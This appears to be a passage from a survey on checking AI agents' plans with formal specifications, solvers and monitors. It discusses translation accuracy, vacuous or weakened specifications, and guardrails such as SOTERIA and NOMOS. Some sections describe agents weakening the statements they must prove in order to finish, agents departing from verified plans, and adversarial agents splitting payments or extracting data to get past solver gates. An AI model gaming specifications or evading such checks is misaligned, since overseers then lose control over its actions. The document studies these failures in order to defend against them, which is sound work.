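Like other checkers, the audit may reject a valid proof. If the agent adds a useful definition partway through a correct proof, the audit rejects it, and the agent has to rewrite the proof without the definition.

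Relying on the audit means trusting more software than relying on the kernel alone. The audit searches the source file for forbidden commands, while the kernel checks the detailed proof that Rocq produces from that file. Liu and colleagues point out that users must therefore trust the program that reads the source, Rocq's compiler, the permitted proof commands, the two libraries and the audit script. A bug in any of these could let an invalid proof through even if the kernel worked perfectly, and nobody has yet verified the audit. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis avoided part of this problem because the tools compared the statements and checked the proof in the exported file, after Lean had processed the source.

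## How accurately models turn instructions into formal statements

Lean's challenge files and ProsaBuddy's audit protect a formal statement that someone has already written. An agent's user is more likely to write "free some space, but don't lose anything", which a language model must then translate into a formal specification. Researchers have measured how often such translations keep the original meaning, but their results depend heavily on what they count as correct, because a solver or proof assistant will accept any well-formed translation, including one that describes a different task.

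### Planning problems

A planning problem in PDDL has two parts. The domain file describes the available actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, gave language models a domain file and an English description of a task and asked them to write the problem file. The tasks came from three standard domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had these results:

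| Test | What passing means | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The file follows the grammar of PDDL. | 96.1% |
| Solving | A planner also finds a plan that reaches the file's goal. | 94.4% |
| Meaning | The file also describes the same problem as the reference file. | 24.8% |

About three-quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. In the archive example, a problem file might mistakenly list a backup as existing at the start. A planner would then return the plan "delete", and a verified validator would correctly accept it.

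Comparing the text of two files wouldn't show whether they mean the same thing, because one problem can be written in many ways. For instance, a goal may leave out facts that have to be true whenever the rest of the goal is. Zuo and colleagues' program adds these facts, turns each problem into a network of objects and facts, and looks for a way to rename the objects that makes the two networks identical. They proved that this test gives the right answer under their definition of equivalence. Models also failed for reasons other than misunderstanding the English. They often gave objects types that the domain file didn't define, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

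Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, on the same tasks. The model could revise its file up to twice, using error messages from the planner and comments from a critic, which was the same model with different instructions. The system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a valid plan and passed the critic's review. On 60 Planetarium problems, it accepted 50% of the final files, but only 27% matched the reference in meaning. With one worked example in the prompt, these figures rose to 58% and 42%.

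The wording of the task strongly affects accuracy. On another benchmark, where a program had generated the English from the formal files, 84% of the model's files matched the references. On problems with times and quantities, the system accepted 73% of the files and only 7% matched, but that comparison counted any unusual encoding as a failure, so many of the files that didn't match may have been correct. Rosa and colleagues report a similar pattern for the much stronger models gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, whose files were usually accepted but agreed less consistently with the references.

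The critic was a poor substitute for a reference file. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, it had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

### Plans in temporal logic

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate both plans and goals. The plans came from PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks in English. For each plan, the model described the possible states and the steps between them, and wrote the goal in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The program NuSMV then checked whether the plan met the goal. For comparison, the models also judged the same plans directly.

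| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translate and check | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Judge directly | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Translate and check | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Judge directly | 0% | 99.6% |

A verdict counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's label of "valid" or "invalid". Ramani and colleagues left out the cases where the translation was malformed and NuSMV gave no verdict. Counting those as failures would lower the formal method's accuracy to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

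Both models did better without the formal step. These plans were evidently easy for GPT-5 to judge, so translating them mainly added opportunities for error. The formal method produces a formal model and a formula that other people can inspect, but the accuracy figure doesn't show that either is right, because a translation can omit half of a plan and still lead to the correct verdict. Ramani and colleagues noticed that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote passed verification without fully reflecting the plan, though they didn't count how many.

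Their specifications also required very little. The formula F(*goal*) means that the goal is eventually true. It places no condition on what happens before then, so an agent that freed 20 gigabytes by deleting somebody's thesis would satisfy it.

### Policies in ordinary language

A company's rules can be reused for thousands of decisions, so it makes sense to spend more effort on translating them. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system from Amazon Web Services called ARc, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. A language model translates the policy into rules for an SMT solver, and experts can correct them. Three models then translate each answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. If *M* stands for the policy's rules, ARc approves the answer when

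*M* and *P* together imply *C*.

In one example, a park charges 50 dollars for admission, or 37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. Visitors can cover up to half of the admission fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior asks whether 35.40 dollars is enough in the low season. It is, because the solver found that using 15 dollars of credits brings the total down to 35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted "no" as the answer, which would be correct without credits, when the visit costs 35.75.

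In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is quite different from the soundness of a checker. A system that approved nothing would score 100%. Their results on 1,689 labelled statements allow a fuller comparison:

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals among all approvals | Correct statements approved |
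|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) | 169 of 1,131 (15%) |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) | 317 of 1,131 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging alone, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) | 622 of 1,131 (55%) |

ARc did not approve 1,510 of the 1,689 statements, including 962 that were correct. Most of its advantage in soundness comes from approving so few statements. About one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for the single model. An and colleagues chose this trade-off for companies that would rather reject a good answer than approve a bad one. It would be much less practical for an agent that has to act, since most of the agent's safe actions would have to be approved some other way.

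### Specifications for programs

A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mistakes a specification can contain with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there.

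| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers. | A verified program may fail on lists with repeats. |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list. | A correct program that relies on sorting fails verification. |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1. | A correct program fails verification. |
| The postcondition allows any position of the number. | A verified program may return the last position instead of the first. |

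Mistakes that make verification fail are a nuisance, but somebody will probably notice them. The other two kinds are more dangerous because they let a faulty program get a valid proof.

Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language. The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on good and bad inputs and outputs. Many of these tests were "hacks", which competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. The best model, gemini-3.1-pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so on 51% to 58%, and open-weight models on 22% to 26%.

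These results date from May 2026, and newer models would presumably score higher. But passing the tests doesn't prove a specification is right, and scores fell as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests. They also tried a language model as the judge, which missed 26% of the failures the tests had caught. Some of the models could write a correct program for a problem but not a correct specification of it.

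Models can also define success too strictly. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write test suites for programming problems in one attempt, without extended reasoning. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions, often because the models had invented requirements or miscalculated the expected output. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checker that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for an agent's work in an online shop. The checker required structured data, but the tool returned a plain user ID, so the checker rejected all nine correct results before it examined the order.

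An overseer also needs a description of the tools, and models can get that wrong in the same way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses SysMoBench, a benchmark in which models describe existing software in a formal language. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code. When asked to describe Etcd's version of the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An agent could make the same mistake by describing a company's payment tool from memory of a similar one, and its proofs would then be about the wrong tool.

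### Mathematical statements

In a much larger test, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models each scored it at least nine out of ten. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and correct its work using Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87% of the statements but counted as faithful for only 58%. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections.

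Newer models are much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted on the first attempt, without tools. Two AI models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found real mistakes in only 4. They attributed the rest to errors by the judge or to textbook statements that were ambiguous or false. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both translating models may have seen these textbooks in training, so the models' true error rates are unknown.

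The result also shows why a judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are bad. When only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%, so most of the time spent investigating rejections goes to false alarms.

Textbook statements are short and use familiar definitions. Xena shows how easily even a short one can go wrong, using this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

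for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says no natural numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this error at once, but other statements rest on definitions too long to check so quickly. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully.

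The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable for a famous theorem, because a random mistake in the definitions would probably make the statement false, and so unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence that the specification for an agent's plan is right, because the most important mistakes there make the specification easier to satisfy, and a proof can't reveal them.

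Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result, as with the 38 or so OpenAI papers from October. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader can see this by comparing the two statements, without understanding either proof.

Large projects can fail more completely. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, but the user couldn't find one of these without a fatal error. Meta's system had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly by asking other AI models.

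### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Bastounis and colleagues direct their main criticism at OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up" in finite time, and published a paper with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem. They object that it doesn't follow the proof in the paper, so it can't show that the written proof is correct. They don't claim to have found an error in that proof.

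They first show the problem with a simple example. Someone wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, but factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this faulty argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof. The claim was true and Lean accepted the proof, but the person's argument was still wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the derivatives of a function's output using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Another estimate has a different formula and proof in the Lean code. These differences don't affect the main theorem, because the Lean code proves it by a different argument, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or use the stronger lemma elsewhere.

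A certificate for an agent's plan doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, so the final statement is what has to be right. The Navier–Stokes mismatches are a reason not to trust an agent's explanation just because its certificate passed, but they are not evidence that certificates for plans are unreliable.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation for each natural number, and defines *n* as the smallest number whose equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that

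(*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The remark is trivial if *n* exists. If every equation has a solution, *n* does not exist, so the text refers to an undefined number and a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it. But no program can always determine whether *n* exists, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. More elaborate examples make the task harder without limit.

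Lean code can hide the problem, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation then sets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark. The same could happen with an agent told to copy the archive to "the lowest-numbered drive with enough room". If no drive has room, the function returns 0, which may be the number of the internal disk.

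The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but an overseer doesn't need one. The translation can state "such a drive exists" as a separate condition that the agent has to prove. If the agent can't prove it, the action doesn't run, and nobody has to decide the question in general. This only helps if whoever writes the translation notices the hidden assumption.

### Empty, contradictory and weakened specifications

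A specification is vacuous if it is true for a reason unrelated to the plan, often because its assumptions can't all hold at once. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how systems translate steps in mathematical reasoning. The original step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", was deliberately wrong; the correct value is 45. When a system called Kimina translated the step, it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable.

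If the requirements contradict each other, no plan can satisfy them and the agent is stuck. Contradictory assumptions instead let every plan pass. For example, a world model that contains both "drive E is always connected" and "drive E is disconnected at the start" would let an agent prove that any deletion is safe.

A specification can also be weakened without becoming empty. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum. All three compile, but one is false because it omits the condition that the set isn't empty. Another changes the order of two phrases. The original theorem is that one point has a value at least as high as every other point's. The altered version is that for every point, there is a point with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because it can be the same point.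 The same change is just as easy to miss in a rule about files. "There is a drive that holds a copy of every file" guarantees a complete backup on one drive, while "for every file, there is a drive that holds a copy" allows the copies to be scattered over several drives.

These mistakes become more likely when a model keeps revising a translation until the software accepts it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203 out of 227. The number of faithful translations rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled without being faithful also rose, from 9 to 76. Among agents with this feedback, translations that took one or two steps were faithful 83% of the time, while those that took 19 to 24 steps were faithful only 11.5% of the time.

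A translator can silently correct a mistake that the overseer needed to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean wouldn't compile such a step, so the system corrected it, despite being instructed to keep the student's meaning. *FaithformBench* calls this silent correction and reports high rates of it in all four models specially trained for translation, and much lower rates in general-purpose models. If an agent's plan contains an error and the translator corrects it, the certificate covers the corrected plan, but the agent carries out the original.

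All of this can happen without bad intentions, but an agent that writes both the statement and the proof also has a motive to weaken the statement. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing the proof may find weakening the statement easier than fixing the bug. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) therefore compares each precondition and postcondition before and after the model has worked on the proof, to see whether the model strengthened, weakened or otherwise changed it. An overseer can forbid such changes, as ProsaBuddy's audit does, or write the statement itself, as the Airlock does.

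A solver can also test directly whether a specification is empty, by looking for at least one state that satisfies all the assumptions and at least one bad plan that the specification rejects. Similarly, ARc counts a translation as support for a claim only if the translation doesn't contradict the claim's premises. *VerusEval* (2026) gives a specification credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification accepts the input, because a precondition that excluded every input would otherwise appear to catch every error. These tests expose completely empty specifications, but a rule about scattered backups would pass them all.

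### Fixing the domain model in advance

Experts can write the description of the tools once and let models translate only the task. This prevents a model from inventing what a delete command does, but the model can still get the starting state or the goal wrong. Planetarium and the experiments by Rosa and colleagues used this approach, so their error rates show how often models make mistakes even with a fixed description.

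A fixed vocabulary may also lack the words for what somebody wants. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals from a company's employees, most of whom hadn't seen the formal domains. Half of the goals in the test can't be expressed in those domains, and the correct response is to say so. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) identifies missing vocabulary as the main obstacle to formalising traffic law. If an archive's domain has no term for "separate device", a model that must produce a translation will probably use "another partition" instead. The translator therefore needs an option to decline, and experts need to extend the domain when it does.

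### Comparing several translations

If several models translate the same sentence, a solver can check whether the translations are logically equivalent even when they look different. The ARc results suggest that requiring agreement helps much less than it would if the models made mistakes independently. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. If three models each had an independent error rate of 10%, all three would be wrong only once in a thousand cases. However, models learn from similar texts and may share a misunderstanding.

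Disagreement between translations of the same instruction may be more useful than agreement, because it often shows that the instruction is unclear. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used repeated translations to find hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices. *NeuroSTAR* compares several candidate translations in temporal logic and guides the models towards a common version. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets. The filtering removed 48% of the data from existing benchmarks as ambiguous or inconsistent, whereas people's instructions won't be filtered this way.

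When two translations of an instruction differ, the solver can produce a case that one accepts and the other rejects. For "back up the archive before deleting it", the case could be a copy on a second partition of the same disk. The overseer can then ask the user whether such a copy counts as a backup.

### Translating back into English

A person who can't read formulas could read an English version instead. But a model asked to write that version may guess the intended meaning and restore whatever the formula left out. *LeanSide* had three cases with errors in both directions. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would also have to establish that the translation back into English is faithful, so the method doesn't remove the problem. ARc avoids part of this danger by generating its English from fixed templates such as "if … then …". The result is clumsy but can't add a condition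 that isn't in the rules, though a poorly chosen variable name could still mislead the reader.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes an automated system that translates a rule into logic, back into English and then into logic again. A solver compares the two formal versions. The system was tested on 227 rules from Texas laws on transport, parks and wildlife. A separate language test found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning among the rules that failed the solver's comparison as among those that passed. An overseer can therefore use the method to choose which translations to examine first, but a mistranslated rule can still pass if both formal versions contain the same mistake. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) had earlier combined translation back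 into English with a comparison of several candidate formal versions.

### Showing people what a specification allows

People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than a general rule. In ARc, a solver can generate test cases from a policy, and an expert marks whether each outcome is right. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) applies a related method to the rules that determine who may use which files in a cloud system. Its tool produces a readable summary of the requests a policy allows, and rejects the summary if it differs too much from the policy. On the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, participants' accuracy rose from 39% to 93%.

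Examples work best when they include both cases that a specification should accept and cases it should reject. Chen and colleagues found that they could effectively remedy overly strict test suites by discarding any that rejected a known correct solution. They also explain that people need help finding missing cases because, unlike a requirement that a model has added, a missing case isn't on the page for a reviewer to see and question.

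An overseer could show the user several possible outcomes of the archive task, such as the archive on an external drive, on a second partition, or on a drive with no other copies. The user would probably reject the partition immediately. But the solver can produce that case only if the world model distinguishes a partition from a separate device, so someone who knows about disks still has to add that distinction.

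## Experiments with agents whose plans are checked by solvers

An accurate translation is of little use if the agent then plans badly or ignores a good plan. Several research teams have tested complete systems, in which a language model proposes something and a symbolic program solves or checks it. To interpret the results, readers need to know who wrote the specification, whether the solver supplied a certificate, how often the agent broke the rules, and how many tasks it completed.

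### From LLM+P to tool calls

In LLM+P, a 2023 system, a language model translates a task into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. People write the action descriptions in advance, so the model supplies only the starting state and the goal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) points out that LLM+P handles only simple true-or-false facts and doesn't monitor the plan while an agent carries it out.

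In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, a language model suggests plans and external programs called critics report any faults in them. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. In other early systems, a model turned a travel request into constraints on dates and prices, and an SMT solver searched for an itinerary that met them.

Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, tested a newer version of the LLM+P approach on 2,550 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing rovers. Two open-weight models built each problem piece by piece through tool calls. The planning software immediately rejected any piece that didn't fit the domain, such as a goal about an object the model had not declared.

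The result was a valid plan for 99% to 100% of the problems. VAL checked the plans against the original problems, so a plan for a mistranslated problem counted as valid only if it also solved the original. But the English descriptions followed fixed templates, and requests people write themselves would be harder to translate.

### When a model checks its own answers

If models could check plans reliably, LLM-Modulo wouldn't need external critics. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds:

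- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with misleading names for the actions and facts.

GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with its own criticism and all earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a simple, error-free program judged the answers, which for the planning problems was VAL. An answer to any of these problems is its own certificate.

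| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker replies only "wrong" | Sound checker gives the first error | Sound checker gives all errors | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

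Checking its own answers made GPT-4 less accurate on every problem except Blocksworld, mainly because it rejected correct answers. The solving loop then discarded them and continued until it ran out of time on worse ones. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings.

With a sound checker, accuracy rose on all four problems. More detailed feedback made little difference except in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question again, up to 15 times, until the checker accepted an answer. GPT-4 was evidently more useful for proposing answers than for criticizing them.

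Extra guesses also have limits. If every attempt at the Game of 24 had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 54% of the problems (1 − 0.95¹⁵). They actually solved 28%, presumably because GPT-4 kept failing on the same hard problems.

Retrying is dangerous when the judge is unreliable. Suppose a model produces 15 bad plans and the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting each one, which is about GPT-4's rate on the Game of 24. The chance that at least one bad plan gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, compared with zero for a sound checker.

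### Whether this holds for newer models

Models now plan far better than GPT-4 did. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Self-checking has also improved. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports that a model produces better plans, without an external checker, when it works through the state and the preconditions of each action. In the trial by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly judged 99.6% of plans. The drop in accuracy that Stechly and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of language models.

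Having models verify actions can still lower performance. Nguyen's *VerAct* found a 41% drop, mainly because the models confused times and made arithmetic errors. The outcome probably depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of rule, and none of these studies repeated the 2025 experiment with current models.

As models make fewer mistakes, a sound checker will improve their accuracy less. It is still useful for confirming which plans are correct, as Corrêa did with a validator.

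### Solvers as guardrails

In VerAct, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic verifier decides whether each may run, given constraints such as medication limits and spending thresholds. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Agents with guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time. These figures do not show who wrote the constraints, whether the verifier produced certificates, or whether anyone scored the episodes by a separate set of rules.

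In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method called executable proof-constrained action. It expresses each intended action in formal logic, and an SMT solver checks it against fixed axioms that the designers wrote. If the action contradicts the axioms, it doesn't run. Suppose an axiom limits the day's transfers to 1,000 euros and an agent splits a payment of 3,000 euros into four of 750. The solver would allow the first payment and block the second, which would bring the total to 1,500 euros.

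Wu and colleagues treat the agent as an attacker that knows all the axioms. In one scenario, it tried to make forbidden transfers in several steps. In another, it spent 12 rounds trying to extract data from a simulated company. No attack succeeded, and the solver blocked no legitimate action in the transfer tests, but these results don't show how often the agent completed tasks.

The system accepts the solver's verdict. Despite the method's name, the agent doesn't send a proof for a separate checker to examine. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent can't tamper with the solver, but the solver could still have bugs like those that fuzzing has found in leading SMT solvers. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses an SMT solver to check tool calls, against constraints that a model and a person translated from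 a written policy.

### Letting users review the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets ordinary users help write the specification. GPT-4 extracts rules from a request, translates them into temporal logic and shows them to the user in English. The user ticks the correct ones or asks for a new translation. A model checker, a program that examines every state a plan can reach, then lists the rules that GPT-4's plan breaks. GPT-4 has up to three attempts to produce a valid plan.

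Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as planning a week or cooking for a dinner party. They rated it higher than GPT-4 alone on performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Lee and colleagues did not count broken rules or completed plans. When they removed the feature for reviewing rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they couldn't correct the translations. One said that if the constraints were wrong, every solution would need double-checking anyway.

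The English version can differ from the formula here too. One of VeriPlan's example rules is that there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. The corresponding formula requires, at most, a party at that time or later, so a party on Thursday would pass. A language model also translates the plan into the model checker's language, which can introduce more mistakes.

Users can also set the strictness of each rule with a slider. A lower setting makes the model checker less likely to test the rule, so a verdict of "valid" covers only the rules that it tested. One participant, planning how to escort members of a family through a hospital, set the rule that nobody may travel alone to 70%. Four participants weren't sure what the percentages did.

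### Verified plans that agents don't follow

SOTERIA checks the whole plan before the agent starts, then checks each action. The plan is a branching network of steps. Dafny, a program verifier that uses the SMT solver Z3, checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path complies with the policy. If a check fails, the model gets an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times.

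One plan cancels an airline reservation if the booking is less than 24 hours old. The airline also forbids cancellation if the passenger has already taken any of the flights. The formal rule requires every cancellation to come after a check that finds no flights flown on the same reservation. Dafny finds a path to the cancellation without such a check and rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

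He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Most came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and the rest from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks with files and other software. A model drafted the 98 formal rules, and people checked and completed them, which took a few hours per set of tasks. The system relies on Dafny's verdict without a separate certificate.

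Agents using SOTERIA broke none of the rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, they completed 88% of the airline tasks without violations, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The advantage was much smaller with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Across five repeated airline tests, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and a simpler rule monitor averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

He and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. These are the numbers of violations across the 50 airline tasks:

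| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same plan with a monitor that checks each action | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan hardly reduced violations, because the agent could still depart from it. With reusable parts, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification, so most of the 12 remaining violations presumably happened when the agent departed from its plan. The monitor eliminated them by checking the agent's actual calls against the rules, without a solver. A certificate for a plan therefore offers protection only if something also makes the agent follow the plan or checks its departures.

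SOTERIA has a stricter mode that permits only the planned actions, but this can block harmless ones. For example, if a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, a plan that covers only the cancellation blocks the lookup. The plans also can't contain loops. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a similar trade-off. Traces of an agent's actions suit monitoring during a run, and graphs of its plan suit checking in advance, but neither representation allows both complete checking in advance and open-ended planning.

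### Why "zero violations" can be nearly automatic

Suppose a gate runs an action only if it satisfies a set of rules *E*, and a scorer later applies the same rules to the actions that ran. The scorer will find no violations, even if the agent chose its tool calls at random. The test can reveal a bug in the gate or a way around it, but it provides no evidence that *E* is the right set of rules.

SOTERIA's zero is of this kind because He and colleagues scored the system against the same rules it enforced. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but an independent test would use rules fixed in advance.

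Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, call this way of scoring circular and avoid it. They had a language model turn the airline and shop policies from τ²-bench into rules for a simple gate, then scored the agents with rules that people had written separately. Without the gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes to airline records broke at least one of these separate rules, compared with 2.6% with the gate. In the shop tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

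The shop's violation rate with the gate was originally measured at 3.3%. An audit then showed that the scoring rules had missed two clauses about refunds and exchanges. Adding them doubled the measured rate, although neither the gate nor the agent's behaviour had changed. A low violation rate may therefore be partly due to gaps in the scoring.

| Trial | Who wrote the rules | Basis for approval | Violations | Completed tasks |
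|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, sound checker | The problems' designers | Direct test of the answer | None among accepted answers | 6% to 87% |
| Saraiva and Kirste | People wrote the domain and models the problem | Planner's plan, which VAL then tested | At most about 1% of problems lacked a valid plan | 99% to 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | The system's designers | Solver's verdict | No successful attacks | No legitimate transfers blocked |
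| Lee and colleagues | A model, with review by the user | Model checker's verdict | Not measured | Not measured |
| He and colleagues | A model, with corrections by people | Dafny's verdict on the plan and a monitor for each action | None, by the enforced rules | 9% to 90% |
| Yu and colleagues | A model, using conditions that people had defined | Direct evaluation of rules | 2.6% and 6.9% of changes, by separate rules | 48% and 50% |

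None of these systems gives a separate checker a proof of a negative claim, such as "no path through this plan breaks a rule". The trials therefore test formal rules and solvers more than certificates.

### What a stronger test would score

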